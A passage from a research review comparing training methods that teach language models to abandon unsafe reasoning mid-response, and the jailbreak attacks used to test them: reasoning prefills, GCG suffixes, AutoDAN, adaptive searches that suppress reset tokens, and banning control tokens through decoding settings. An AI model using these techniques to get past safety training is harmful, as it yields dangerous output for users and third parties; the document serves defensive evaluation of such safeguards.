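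Peng and colleagues also trained distilled Llama 8B to use a reset token, following the method of Zhang, Chi and colleagues. This model gave safe answers to 67.5% of requests with a prefill, a lower rate than even the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reset token, because they trained the reset model with fine-tuning and DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

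Three further experiments varied the prefills. All used distilled Llama 8B and prefilled only harmful requests. Safety was highest when an intermediate share of these requests was prefilled. When all of them were, the model got less practice at starting safe reasoning by itself. Larger shares also made it less helpful on benign requests. Qi and colleagues had likewise left half of their recovery examples without a harmful opening.

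Safety generally improved as prefills grew from 100 to 500 words, with no loss of helpfulness, but both declined at 700 words. Prefilling safe reasoning did worse than using no prefills, because the model could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given.

RECAP changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. On disguised harmful requests without a prefill, the model reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues also recorded where the model first did so when its reasoning was prefilled.

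| Part of the model's own reasoning | Share of first reflections |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 31.1% |
| Second quarter | 32.1% |
| Third quarter | 24.8% |
| Last quarter | 12.0% |

The researchers take this as evidence that the model does more than detect the end of the prefill. It also means that more than two-thirds of first reflections came after the model had already written at least a quarter of its own reasoning. Some of that text could be harmful, and scores based on final answers would not reflect it.

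### Removing the room to reconsider

Peng and colleagues designed two attacks to target RECAP's recovery. The first replaces all of the reasoning with unsafe text, so the model must answer immediately. After RECAP training, safety scores were 98.1% for distilled Llama 8B and 96.5% for distilled Qwen 14B, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

When the models could not keep reasoning, the ordinary models scored 7 to 9 points lower than in the earlier test, while the RECAP models scored less than 2 points lower. RECAP therefore seems to teach models both to correct unsafe reasoning before they answer and to reject it when they write the answer. The comparison is rough and assumes that both tests used similar unsafe text.

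In the second attack, the attacker waits for the model to recover, tells it to start over, and inserts the unsafe reasoning again. The table shows safety scores for up to three rounds.

| Training | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| RECAP | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.4% |

RECAP's scores on 313 requests correspond to four unsafe answers after one round and eight after three.

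Both attacks are adaptive in that their designers knew how the defence worked, but they are quite simple. Neither searches for the unsafe reasoning most likely to defeat a particular model, and the scores don't account for an attacker who can try many different prefills on each request, as Struppek and colleagues' attacker could.

### Learning from the model's own failures

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave RECAP a harder test by prefilling unsafe reasoning that models had written in response to disguised harmful requests. They built their own version of RECAP because Meta's code was not yet public. The table shows the share of final answers judged safe.

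| Starting model | Training | 50-token prefill | 500-token prefill | All of the unsafe reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | RECAP | 38.9% | 19.8% | 14.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | RECAP | 72.4% | 45.5% | 40.7% |
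| Distilled Llama 8B | Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 60.4% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 83.0% | 81.1% |

RECAP scored far below the 98.7% that Peng and colleagues reported, and on Qwen3-8B it did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning once the prefill reached 500 tokens. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. The requests here were disguised, the researchers chose cases in which a model had already gone wrong, and their version of RECAP used yes-or-no rewards. That version wasn't obviously faulty, though, since the distilled Llama model gave safe answers to 98.9% of the plain StrongREJECT requests.

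Self-ReSET keeps collecting the model's new mistakes during training. A safety classifier reads the model's reasoning and finds the point where it turns unsafe. The software cuts the reasoning there and stores it in a buffer that holds the 256 most recent cases. The model then practises continuing from these cases and is rewarded for a safe and suitable final answer. Because the cases come from the current model, they change as it improves, whereas RECAP's prefills are fixed in advance.

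Of 2,935 samples of partial reasoning, 94.2% of those the classifier flagged were unsafe, but it missed 904 unsafe samples. The kinds of mistakes it tends to miss will rarely enter the buffer, so the model will get little practice on them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also measured a recovery rate:

recovery rate = P(safe final answer | unsafe reasoning)

For the 100 imaginary responses above, the recovery rate would be 60 / 80, or 75%. Self-ReSET had a substantially higher recovery rate than the other reinforcement learning methods on two sets of jailbreak requests. The recovery rate counts harmful reasoning followed by a refusal as a success, so it doesn't measure how harmful the reasoning was.

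Subtler attacks remained difficult for every method. H-CoT, an attack from 2025, hides harmful intent in reasoning steps that look harmless. Against it, distilled Qwen 7B gave safe answers 2.0% of the time with RECAP, and distilled Llama 8B did so 10.5% of the time. With Self-ReSET, the rates were 23.5% and 37.0%.

### Fine-tuning on corrected mistakes

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to recover. They wanted to counter what they call the snowball effect, in which a small error early in the reasoning grows until the answer is harmful. GPT-4o rated each step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful), and average ratings began below 1.5 and often passed 4 by the end. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had selected reasoning that started safely and ended in a harmful answer. The ratings therefore show how such failures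 develop but don't measure how common they are.

Each AdvChain training example starts from sound reasoning, c₁ … cₙ. For a harmful request, a teacher model inserts a passage that is tempted to comply, followed by one that recognises the mistake:

c₁ … cₖ, temptation, correction, cₖ₊₁ … cₙ

Examples with harmful requests end with a refusal. In those with benign requests, the inserted passage contains unnecessary hesitation, and the model then corrects itself and helps. The full set contained 800 examples of temptation and 200 of hesitation. More temptation examples made models safer, and more hesitation examples made them less likely to refuse harmless requests.

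Training maximises

log P(c₁ … cₖ, temptation, correction, cₖ₊₁ … cₙ, answer | x)

AdvChain includes the temptation in the text the model is trained to produce, so the model learns to write the unsafe passage as well as the correction. Qi and colleagues' loss and RECAP both avoid this by treating the unsafe text as context. AdvChain could do the same by treating the first k steps and the temptation as context. As published, it might teach a model to produce unsafe reasoning before a safe answer, and a judge that reads only the answer would not detect this.

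To test the method, Zhu and colleagues took 150 cases in which distilled Qwen 7B had refused. A teacher model rewrote the reasoning to turn towards compliance, and the tested model continued from there. The table shows how often the final answer was harmful.

| Training | Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 30.0% |
| STAR-1, which uses only sound reasoning | 54.7% | 12.7% |
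| AdvChain | 9.3% | 8.7% |

Training on reasoning that contains mistakes clearly helped the distilled model, but on Qwen3-4B, AdvChain beat STAR-1 by only 6 cases out of 150. The test also resembles the training data, since a teacher model inserted a harmful turn into sound reasoning in both.

AdvChain caused few extra refusals. The distilled model refused 18.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 16.8% before training, while STAR-1 raised the rate to 42.0%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the examples depend on the teacher model and may not cover every kind of violation.

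### Reasoning prefills on released models

In their survey, Struppek and colleagues also tested reasoning prefills on models as their developers released them. The table compares the results with those for attacks that bypass the reasoning stage, some of which appeared earlier. The rates again use the strict two-judge measure.

| Model | Reasoning prefill, best single strategy | Reasoning prefill, any of 23 strategies | Reasoning bypassed, best single strategy | Reasoning bypassed, any of 23 strategies |
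|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.3% | 25.1% | 90.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.8% | 25.7% | 92.2% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.6% | 97.8% | 91.1% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (updated) | 96.1% | 99.4% | 66.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-2507 235B Thinking | 43.0% | 84.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 32.4% | 75.4% | – | – |

For the last two models, the researchers did not report bypass results separately, because the models largely ignored the attempt and reasoned anyway.

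The reasoning stage evidently protects GPT-OSS. When generic prefills were inserted into its reasoning, the 120B model usually explained briefly why the request was disallowed and then refused. When the attack bypassed the reasoning stage, the model gave at least one harmful response to every request. For DeepSeek-R1, the best single strategy instead worked better inside the reasoning than after it.

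Counting only final answers would probably make DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models look considerably safer. Struppek and colleagues report that when attacks on these models succeed, nearly all of the harmful text appears in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal. They don't give rates for final answers alone, so their figures can't be compared directly with RECAP's.

The two judges also disagreed much more about responses with prefilled reasoning. The next table shows the success rate of the best single strategy under each judge.

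| Model | GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Instruct, which doesn't reason first | 88.8% | 99.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 87.7% | 97.2% | 32.4% |

Much of Qwen3-Next Thinking's apparent robustness therefore depends on the rule that both judges must agree on the same response. GPT-OSS-120B's 25.1% also depends on this rule, since the figure is 40.2% under one judge alone and 84.4% under the other. Qwen3Guard may flag responses too readily here. When GPT-OSS-120B had no prefill, Qwen3Guard flagged at least one response to 46.9% of the requests, compared with 7.8% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

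Prefills tailored to a particular model were more effective. One written for GPT-OSS succeeded on 92.2% of requests without bypassing the reasoning stage, and it reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by only 4.8 points. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised the success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning early raised it to 83.8%. These results took little prompt engineering. The unsafe reasoning in RECAP's tests was not tailored to the model.

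## Attacks that suppress the reversal

Peng and colleagues attacked RECAP by giving the model no chance to reconsider. When a model is trained to reset by emitting a control token, the attacker has a more definite target. The attack must obtain harmful text and also keep that token unlikely throughout the output.

### A small chance at every token

Zhang and colleagues compare a reset-trained model to text generation with a classifier attached, which checks the response again after each token. If rₜ is the probability of a reset at token t, the chance that a response of n tokens contains no reset is

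P(no reset) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If the chance of a reset is a constant 0.67% per token, about 26% of 200-token responses will contain no reset ((1 − 0.0067)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). The table gives this share for other lengths and probabilities.

| Chance of a reset per token | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

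In real models, the chance of a reset varies more from token to token, because it depends on what the model has just written. A 200-token response might have a 90% chance of a reset at one token and no chance at the other 199. The average would be 0.45% per token, lower than in the example, but only 10% of such responses would avoid a reset. The attacker therefore has to suppress the reset at the token where it is most likely, and a low average is not enough.

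These figures apply to random sampling. Under greedy decoding, the model produces a reset only when the reset is the most likely next token. A token with a probability of 0.67% almost never is, because the remaining probability would have to be spread over at least 149 other tokens, none of them more likely. An attacker who holds the reset at 0.67% throughout will therefore avoid it practically every time. Under sampling, the same attacker avoids it 26% of the time but can try again, and ten independent tries give about a 95% chance of at least one 200-token response without a reset. The attack succeeds only if such a response is also harmful.

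### An optimised attack on reset training

Zhang and colleagues designed an adaptive attack to defeat their own method. It builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack that appends a string to the request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until a chosen harmful opening becomes likely. Their version adds a penalty wherever the probability of a reset exceeds 0.67% (e⁻⁵). It also extends the target text as the model writes more, because a string that prevents a reset in the opening may not prevent one later.

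The attacker knows the defence and the weights but can change only the prompt. For each prompt, the search ran for up to an hour on one Nvidia H100, using about four times as much computation as standard GCG. The researchers ran standard GCG on a random sample of 200 requests. They apparently used 200 for the adaptive attack too, since all its results are multiples of half a percentage point.

The table also includes AutoDAN, which uses a language model to rewrite hand-written jailbreak prompts and does not account for resets. The table shows attack success rates after DPO, with reset rates in brackets.

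| Model | Training | GCG | Adaptive attack | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Without resets | 77.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | With resets | 32.0% (53.0%) | 27.5% (34.5%) | 60.0% (23.5%) |
| Llama-3-8B | Without resets | 62.5% | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | With resets | 16.5% (69.0%) | 21.0% (36.5%) | 37.0% (84.5%) |

On Llama, the adaptive attack cut the reset rate from 69.0% to 36.5%, but the attack success rate rose only from 16.5% to 21.0%, or nine more requests out of 200. On Gemma, it did no better than standard GCG. With samples this small, chance could easily explain either difference in success.

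Models trained to reset through fine-tuning alone had almost no protection. Under the adaptive attack, they reset in 1.5% of responses, and the attack succeeded on 80.0% of requests for Gemma and 74.0% for Llama, slightly more than for the models without resets. However, the attack had little resetting to suppress, because these models had reset in only 2.0% and 4.0% of responses under standard GCG.

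### Robustness or a weak attack

Zhang and colleagues call the DPO-trained models "remarkably resistant" to the adaptive attack. They argue that a check at every token is hard to optimise away and that a bigger search budget makes little difference. Against Llama without resets, the adaptive attack is just GCG with a longer search, which raised success by 10.5 points. Against the reset-trained Llama, the gain was 4.5 points. The smaller gain fits the claim of resistance, but the longer search alone could explain all of it, so suppressing resets may have contributed nothing.

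The adaptive attack often seems to have prevented a reset without obtaining harmful text. Under this attack, 63.5% of Llama's responses contained no reset but only 21.0% of all responses were harmful, so at least 42.5% had no reset and were still judged safe. Under standard GCG, the minimum was 14.5%. For Gemma, the minimum was 38.0% under the adaptive attack and 15.0% under standard GCG. A model that has written nothing harmful has no reason to reset, so part of the fall in reset rates may come from the search failing to obtain harmful text. The search also ends as soon as a response begins with the target text and finishes without a reset. It doesn't check whether the rest is harmful, so it can stop too early.

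AutoDAN did much better on both models, even though nobody had adapted it to resets. The adaptive attack's 21.0% and 27.5% are therefore well below what an attacker with the same access could achieve.

AutoDAN's result on Llama also suggests that the model can write harmful text after a reset. Only 15.5% of the responses contained no reset, yet 37.0% were harmful. If both rates describe the same responses, at least 21.5 percentage points of the success rate came from text written after a reset, and at least a quarter of the replacement responses were harmful. The attack prompt stays in the model's context after the reset and can evidently work a second time. The adaptive attack was designed on the assumption that everything after a reset is safe, so it did not target the replacement response. A provider that returned a fixed refusal after every reset would limit AutoDAN's success rate on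 Llama to 15.5%. This would protect Gemma much less, because 76.5% of its responses contained no reset.

GCG may also be a poor starting point. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable and recommends attacks that work directly on text. GCG results can also be misleading. GCG succeeded against Circuit Breakers 10.7% to 13.4% of the time in tests by Sel, Keshava and colleagues, but an attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time on a different set of requests.

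Small changes to an existing attack can matter as much as a new method. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Schwinn and Geisler, who made three changes to an attack from the original Circuit Breakers evaluation and then broke both released Circuit Breakers models every time. The attack feeds the model numerical inputs that need not correspond to real text, so it requires access to the weights and would not work through an ordinary API.

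The reset test therefore shows that one kind of search has trouble with resets, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker can do.

### Asking again

An attacker can also send the same unmodified prompt repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Gemma as well as Llama, using the ten samples per request mentioned earlier. The table gives the share of requests with at least one unsafe response. Its last column shows what the ten-sample rate would be if every request carried the same risk and the responses were independent.

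| Model | Training | One response | Worst of ten | Worst of ten, if all requests were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Without resets | 25.2% | Over 80% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | With resets | 7.6% | 39% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | Without resets | 14.4% | 66% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | With resets | 2.8% | 16% | 25% |

The measured rates are lower than those in the last column because the risk is concentrated in some requests. Each extra try considerably raises the attacker's chance of success on those requests, but others stay safe no matter how many times the attacker tries.

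Zhang and colleagues describe the reset-trained models as "asymptotically" safer because their unsafe rates grow more slowly with the number of tries. Ten tries are too few to establish this, and on Llama the relative advantage narrowed, from about five times safer with one response to about four times safer with ten. Resets force an attacker to try more often, but the researchers say that safety under sampling is still far below what users expect.

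The two attacks might also work well together. Preparing a prompt for the adaptive attack takes up to an hour, but resending the finished prompt takes almost no time. The attack's 21.0% success rate on Llama apparently comes from a single greedy response per prompt, and the paper doesn't report the result of sampling many responses to an optimised prompt.

RLBF, which rewards a model for deleting its own harmful passages, held up well when an attacker could vary the decoding settings. Sel, Keshava and colleagues tested this attack on two sets of harmful requests. On the first, it succeeded 84.3% of the time against an ordinary chat model and 1.0% of the time against a model trained with RLBF. On the second, the rates were 54.9% and 3.7%. The control tokens remained available throughout these tests.

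### Blocking the control tokens

An attacker with full control of decoding can forbid the control tokens instead of searching for a prompt. Sel, Keshava and colleagues blocked these tokens in RLBF to find out how much its safety depends on backtracking. They used ordinary harmful requests with no attack added. They probably tested Llama 3 1B, since the results for the unblocked models match those for that model elsewhere in the paper.

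| Model | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22% |
| BSAFE+ | 14% |
| RLBF | 1% |
| RLBF, backtracking blocked in the middle of the response | 7% |
| RLBF, backtracking blocked everywhere | 18% |

When backtracking was blocked everywhere, the RLBF model was only four points safer than a model trained by reinforcement learning without backtracking. The researchers suggest that RLBF also teaches the model to avoid writing harmful text in the first place, but this result suggests that the effect is small. Most of the protection comes from removing harmful text after it is written, as expected from the reward scheme.

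Blocking backtracking only in the middle of the response raised the rate to 7%, so reversals there prevent a substantial share of the harm. The paper doesn't say where the middle begins and ends.

The reset-trained Llama depended less on its reset token. A logit bias that divides the odds of a reset by about 485 million, nearly banning the token, doubled the model's unsafe rate to about 3%. That was still below the 5.2% of the model trained without resets, probably because many of the resets had replaced text that was already safe. The two studies used different requests, and neither combined blocking the token with a jailbreak or a prefill.

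The blocking experiment also helps interpret RLBF's result under the adaptive attack. Standard GCG succeeded against RLBF on 4.7% of requests in one benchmark and 4.3% in another. Sel, Keshava and colleagues got the same two rates with Zhang and colleagues' adaptive version, altered to suppress the backtracking tokens. The rates for BSAFE+ changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The success rate probably stayed unchanged because the optimised prompts failed to suppress the tokens. If they had succeeded, the rate would likely have risen, since RLBF became much less safe when the researchers blocked the tokens directly, even without an attack. The paper doesn't report how often the model backtracked during the attack, which would settle the matter, or how much computation the search used. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the mechanism is robust or the search stopped too soon.

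### A banned reflection tag

In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct itself in words and mark the correction with a tag. They designed it to defend against indirect jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request inside a puzzle or story so that the model reconstructs it while answering. The harmful text then tends to appear later in the response than with a direct request.

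Training has two stages. In the first, the model responds to 1,500 disguised harmful requests, and the software cuts each response after a randomly chosen step. GPT-5 then writes a reflection on what is wrong with the text so far and suggests a safer direction. A safe continuation completes the example:

harmful opening, reflection, safer direction, safe continuation

One tag marks the reflection and another marks the new direction. The model learns this pattern through supervised fine-tuning on these examples and 500 ordinary instructions. The paper doesn't mention masking the harmful opening from the loss. If the loss included it, the model also learned to write harmful openings, as a model trained with AdvChain does.

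The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each request and receives a reward for a safe final answer, with a bonus or penalty of 0.3 if it reflected.

| Final answer | Did the model reflect? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | 1.3 |
| Safe | No | 1.0 |
| Harmful | No | 0 |
| Harmful | Yes | −0.3 |

The penalty discourages empty reflection that still leads to a harmful answer. But a model gets less reward for refusing immediately than for reflecting before it refuses, and nothing penalises needless reflection, whereas RLBF penalises unnecessary deletions.

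Ma and colleagues tested whether the model relied on its reflection tag by setting the tag's score to minus infinity, so the model could never produce it. The table shows the share of responses judged harmless. WildChat contains toxic requests from real conversations, and DRA is a method for disguising harmful requests.

| Model | WildChat | DRA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 10.0% |
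| REFLECTOR | 81.2% | 92.3% |
| REFLECTOR, reflection tag banned | 80.0% | 90.8% |

The ban increased the number of harmful responses by six out of 500 on WildChat and by eight out of 520 on DRA. The researchers conclude that the model has internalised the correction and does not depend on the tag.

The contrast with RLBF is partly due to the two designs. Without RLBF's tokens, the harmful passage stays in the response even if the model apologises for it. REFLECTOR's tag only labels the sentences that follow, and the model can still write those sentences without the tag.

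The model could therefore be reflecting in other words, or using the tag for the new direction, which the researchers did not ban, as a cue to turn back. Either would show that the reversal doesn't need one particular token. The reversal could still fail if an attacker tried to suppress the reflection as a whole, for example by also making its usual opening words less likely.

Another possibility is that the model often doesn't need to reflect. In a separate test on 100 harmful requests, REFLECTOR always responded safely and reflected in 85% of cases, but the original model had responded safely to 76%. If both figures cover the same requests, at least 61 of the 85 reflections were on requests the original model had handled safely without reflecting. Banning the tag would do little harm in such cases. This explanation fits DRA less well, because DRA defeated the original model 90% of the time.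 However, the researchers used DRA to generate the training requests, so REFLECTOR may have learned to recognise the disguise and refuse immediately.

Response lengths weakly support the idea that refusals came earlier. On one set of harmful requests, the average response grew from 296 tokens to 392 after the first stage of training, then shrank to 303 after the second. The model may have reflected less often or more briefly after the second stage.

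Ma and colleagues report only how many responses were harmless when the tag was banned. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to read the responses and count those that refuse at once, those that reflect without the tag, and those that turn back at the other tag. It would also help to know how much harmful text comes before the correction. The paper describes its safety reward as a judgement of the final output, and in its example the model begins to describe a cyberattack before it reflects. If the evaluation also judged only the final part, it would not count that opening against the model.

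### What changes after a download

Zhang and colleagues' adaptive test protects the reset token, so it greatly overstates the effort needed by an attacker who has downloaded the model. An hour of optimisation only halved Llama's reset rate in the test, but such an attacker can reduce it to zero by changing a single decoding setting.

The test also leaves out an attacker who both bans the reset and writes a prefill. Short prefills rarely succeeded against the reset-trained Llama, but the model reset in 98.9% of its responses to them. Without resets, these prefills could succeed far more often, though perhaps not as often as against the baseline model, because DPO also made harmful continuations less probable. Zhang and colleagues don't report this combination, although it would be easy to test and would be more informative about a downloaded model than the adaptive attack is.

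Other defences for open-weight models have also failed against simple methods. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that editing the weights or prefilling raised attack success from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

### What a convincing test needs

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. An optimiser, a trained model or people repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and built on what worked. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time.

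None of the 12 defences trains a model to reverse course, so these results don't measure how well resets or backtracking would resist attack. They do suggest that surviving one automated attack is too little evidence of robustness, especially when the defence's developers also designed the attack. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for others to try.

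The attacker should also aim for a harmful response in the form the user would receive. Against a model that can reset, an attacker can achieve this by preventing the reset or by corrupting the replacement response. An evaluation should try both and report the percentage of responses that are harmful separately for those with and without a reset. The overall success rate and the reset rate are only enough to calculate bounds on these percentages.

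A low success rate is better evidence for a defense if the same attack reliably breaks an undefended model. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a separate attacker model against each target, and these attackers broke the undefended models nearly 100% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack failed on 27% of requests even against the Llama model without resets, so some of its failures against the trained model are not evidence that resets work.

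Shah and colleagues' results also show that an adaptive attack can change the ranking of defences. They compared two ways of training GPT-OSS-20B to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text the model has been asked to process. One method trains the model to give the same output with and without the injection, and the other trains it to have the same internal state.

| Training | Success of fixed attacks on one benchmark | Success of the trained attacker |
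|---|---|---|
| Same output | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| Same internal state | 29.6% | 37.0% |

The method that looked much better against fixed attacks did worse once attackers could adapt, with eight tries per example. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with direct access to the model's gradients, so attacks on a downloaded model may succeed more often than they found.

The number of responses an attacker can generate can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on the same model. The first trailed by 32 points when it was allowed one response and the second up to 25, but led by 50 points when each was allowed at most five. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the second attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole change in ranking. They recommend plotting success against the number of tries, because a single figure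 doesn't show whether a model rarely fails or fails only after persistent attempts.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe responses. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge's accuracy over the whole procedure, including the step that selects the worst response. They also advise using a different judge from the one that guided the attack, since an attacker who optimises against a judge may just learn to fool it. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

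Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks soon failed against new ones. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training searched for new attacks on the current model at every stage, and even then only to the kinds of attack used in the search. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of adversarial training as a next step for resets. RLBF and Self-ReSET do part of this by training on mistakes the current model makes, but neither trains against an attacker that searches for ways to suppress the correction.

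## Transfer to unseen attacks and kinds of harm

Reset training gave the least protection against AutoDAN, whose prompts looked nothing like the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN succeeded against the reset-trained Llama-3-8B 37.0% of the time even though the model reset 84.5% of the time, so at least a quarter of the replacement responses were harmful.

Gemma-2-2B mostly failed to detect a problem, whereas Llama usually detected one but often failed to recover. Gemma reset in only 47 of 200 responses, and 120 were harmful, so at least 73 harmful responses contained no reset. An unfamiliar attack can disrupt either detection or recovery, and a high reset rate is evidence only of detection.

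On ordinary harmful requests, Llama's results fit Zhang and colleagues' remark that responses after a reset are almost always safe. At most 3.0% of its responses after a reset were harmful, which would be the share if every harmful response had followed a reset. The same limit for Gemma is 10.1%. Under AutoDAN, between 25% and 44% of Llama's responses after a reset were harmful.

The researchers suggest that AutoDAN works well because its long prompts, which read like handwritten jailbreaks, are very different from anything the model had in its training data. The table shows how much reset training reduced each attack's success rate compared with the baseline model.

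| Attack | Reduction on Gemma | Reduction on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 77% | 97% |
| GCG | 58% | 74% |
| AutoDAN | 27% | 56% |

The order fits their explanation. A prefill puts a harmful opening after a plain request, which is close to the training setup. GCG and AutoDAN both alter the request, and AutoDAN alters it more. But GCG's strings don't resemble the training prompts either, so distance from the training data can't fully explain the order. AutoDAN's prompt may also keep working after the reset when a meaningless string would not. Researchers could test this by removing the attack text after the reset and checking whether the replacement becomes safe.

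### Four kinds of novelty

An attack can differ from the training examples in at least four ways. The prefill can come from a new source, such as a different model. The attack can be of a new type, as AutoDAN was here. The request can concern a kind of harm that the training data left out, or it can be in a new language or format. Robustness to one of these differences is weak evidence of robustness to the others, so the table lists them separately.

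| Study | Prefill source | Attack type | Harm category | Language or format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (resets) | New: a stock opening | New: GCG and AutoDAN | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sel, Keshava and colleagues (RLBF) | Unclear | New: GCG and altered decoding | Not tested | Not tested |
| Peng and colleagues (RECAP) | New: another model, in one case from another family | New: code disguises, rewriting and GCG | Not tested | New format (code), no new language |
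| Ma and colleagues (REFLECTOR) | No prefill test | New: several disguises and multi-turn attacks | Not tested | New formats, no new language |
| Zhu and colleagues (AdvChain) | Similar to training | Probably new: two sets of jailbreaks | Not tested | Not tested |

Trained course reversal seems to transfer most easily to prefills from a new source. When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on unsafe reasoning from a Llama model instead of a Qwen model, each of its six safety and over-refusal scores changed by less than one point. The test prefills came from a Qwen model, so the version trained on Llama's reasoning was tested on prefills from a different model family than the one that produced its training data.

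That result may not extend to harder prefills. RECAP scored much lower in the Self-ReSET tests, which changed both the source of the reasoning and the type of request.

### A second test of resets

In *ERPO*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained their own reset models to compare with a new method. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, first without reset training and then with it. Both versions went through fine-tuning and DPO.

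| Attack | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% → 0.4% | 47.5% → 22.5% | 9.0% → 1.3% |
| Prefill | 90.8% → 0.2% | 76.3% → 21.3% | 88.5% → 0.6% |
| GCG | 72.0% → 51.0% | 45.0% → 41.0% | 58.3% → 53.3% |
| AutoDAN | 80.0% → 82.0% | 57.5% → 52.5% | 76.7% → 56.7% |

Resets again stopped most prefills, but they did much less against attacks on the prompt than in the original study. AutoDAN succeeded more than half the time on every test set, and resets made no difference to it on AdvBench. Judging by the percentages, GCG and AutoDAN probably ran on only 50 to 80 requests per set, so small differences are weak evidence. The table has no reset rates, so it is unclear whether these models failed to notice the harm or failed to recover from it.

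The same researchers also retrained the released chat version of Llama-3-8B, against which AutoDAN had never succeeded on any of the three sets. AutoDAN succeeded 51.1% to 80.0% of the time after DPO without resets, and 46.3% to 51.7% after reset training. Resets reduced the increase, but both retrained models were still far more vulnerable to AutoDAN than the original. A developer who adds resets to a finished chat model should therefore compare the result with both the original model and a retrained baseline.

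Training on the synthetic preference pairs from *Course-Correction* had nearly the opposite effect. AutoDAN's success rate stayed at zero, but prefills succeeded 56.2% to 59.6% of the time, compared with 57.5% to 79.4% before training. Protection against jailbreak prompts evidently doesn't guarantee protection against prefills, or vice versa.

Feng and colleagues' own method, ERPO, did far better. It teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers, and some training examples begin with part of an unsafe answer, so the model also practises reversing course. Against a model trained this way from the base version of Llama-3-8B, GCG and AutoDAN succeeded at most 1.7% of the time and prefills at most 3.8%. ERPO also adds written safety rules and reasoning from stronger models, so the gain can't be credited to course reversal alone. GCG and AutoDAN usually optimise for an agreeable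 opening, but an ERPO model opens with its reasoning, so an attacker might do better by optimising for reasoning that declares the request safe.

### Optimised suffixes and altered decoding

RLBF's training data contained neither GCG-style suffixes nor attacks that alter the decoding settings. The table shows attack success rates for both.

| Attack | Test set | RLBF | BSAFE+ | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning without backtracking | Ordinary chat model |
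|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | AdvBench | 4.7% | 6.6% | 10.7% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 5.7% | 13.4% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Altered decoding | MaliciousInstruct | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Altered decoding | HEx-PHI | 3.7% | 5.0% | 12.4% | 51.7% | 54.9% |

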